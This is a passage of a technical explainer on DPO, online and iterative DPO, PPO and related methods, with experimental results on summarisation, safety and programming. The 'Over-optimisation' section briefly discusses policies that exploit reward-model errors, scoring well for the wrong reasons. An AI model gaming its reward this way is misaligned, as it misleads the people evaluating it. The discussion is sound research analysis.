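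Shi and colleagues tested the main predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning performed better than online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the current policy. When they trained only the last layers of the reward model, online DPO performed better. The results match the theory, but Shi and colleagues created both weaknesses deliberately, so the experiment can't show which one has the larger effect in a modern model.

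### When judging is easier than writing

In practice, the reward model and the policy often start from the same network and learn from the same preference pairs. This is close to the setting where offline preference losses and reinforcement learning should reach the same policy. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this setup and still found a gap between the two methods.

One experiment compared offline and online DPO on Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts, using the same loss and hyperparameters for both. Offline DPO trained on human preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs scored them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Online DPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o after the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO. This second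 improvement also appeared on a measure that did not use the judge, which combined how well the policy fitted the human preferences with how close it stayed to the reference policy.

This is puzzling because online DPO had no additional human judgements. The reward model's labels come from the original pairs, and sampling from the policy cannot reveal anything new about what people want. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

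| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference | same regularisation in both methods | the gap remained |
| More samples make the optimisation easier | nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | pairs from a single policy, labelled by GPT-4o | online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy |
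| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training data | reward models were already better there |

The third test also supports a simpler explanation: part of the original gap may have come from using human preference pairs whose responses other models had written. When the pairs came from the starting policy instead, online DPO from that policy did about as well as offline DPO.

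The fourth result led them to their own hypothesis. For many tasks, recognising a good response takes a simpler function than producing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from the preference data, and reinforcement learning derives the policy from that rule. DPO has to find that policy directly, among many that are more complicated. Both methods could represent the same solution, but the two-stage method needs less data to find it.

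To test whether judging summaries is easy, they used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones brought no clear gain. This fits the hypothesis, although the amount of preference data may also have limited performance. The hypothesis predicts little gain from online training on tasks where writing a good response is about as easy as recognising one.

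### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss and changes only where the responses come from, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. With the right source of responses, the choice of loss makes little difference. When a pair's implicit reward difference is close to the true one, DPO's gradient is proportional to the error, as in REBEL's regression, times a factor that shrinks for pairs the policy already separates clearly. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling method that offsets this factor by choosing those pairs more often. Relative to its probability under the policy, a pair with an implicit reward difference of 5 is sampled 38 times as often as a pair with no difference.

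Online DPO approximately follows the gradient of the KL-regularised reward. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow, and in the GPT-2 experiments reinforcement learning had a clear advantage when the reward scale was large. Online sampling also can't remove the limits of a restricted policy. In the example with two good responses, online DPO stays at the reference policy, just as offline DPO does.

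Xu and colleagues compared PPO with iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples a batch of responses, labels them and trains on them. The safety results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results are for Code Llama with 34 billion. Helpfulness is scored relative to a published model. On APPS, a problem is solved if one of five programs passes. CodeContests allows ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs.

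| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

With new samples, DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. On programming, the model trained with iterative DPO did worse than the model it started from, even though test cases provided nearly perfect labels. The gap between PPO and iterative DPO was smaller in ordinary dialogue, where PPO won 36% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, iterative DPO won 28%, and the rest were ties.

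These results don't isolate the effect of the loss. When the model found no correct program for an APPS problem, iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so its data were only partly on-policy. PPO also benefited from careful tuning. Without advantage normalisation, large batches and a slowly moving reference policy, it solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, far fewer than the supervised model did.

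The models in these comparisons are also old. GRPO beat every offline loss in Li's 2026 runs, which is consistent with the earlier results, but Li did not tune the runs for each loss.

### Over-optimisation, diversity and forgetting

Reinforcement learning can over-optimise a reward model by finding responses that score well for the wrong reasons, and the risk grows as the policy moves further from the reference policy. DPO still has this problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that any policy that exploits a reward model's errors is also a possible solution for DPO.

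In the summarisation experiments of Song and colleagues, DPO's policy had a larger KL divergence than HyPO's, but its summaries won less often. HyPO's KL divergence also grew less over five passes through the data. Following one policy's quality as its KL divergence grows would test over-optimisation more directly than comparing two methods.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's responses less varied. One sign is that the model solves more problems with a few attempts but fewer with many. Xu and colleagues' programming experiments contain an example:

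| Method on CodeContests | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| PPO, basic version | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO, all three improvements | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO gained at 10 attempts and lost at 1,000, while the improved version gained at all three attempt counts. The share of problems solved measures variety only indirectly, but on this measure a loss of variety is not inevitable. The rates are consistent with a set of 117 problems, so the drop from 12.0% to 7.7% would be only five problems. The table has no figures for DPO.

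Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning makes a model forget less. Song and colleagues' chat experiment provides a limited comparison between DPO and HyPO, which adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO. They trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and 73.8% with HyPO, but drops of about one point are within the sampling error of a test of that size. The average over five general benchmarks rose slightly with both methods. Sampling from the current policy may have preserved some conversational ability, but HyPO still uses DPO's preference loss, so the result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself.
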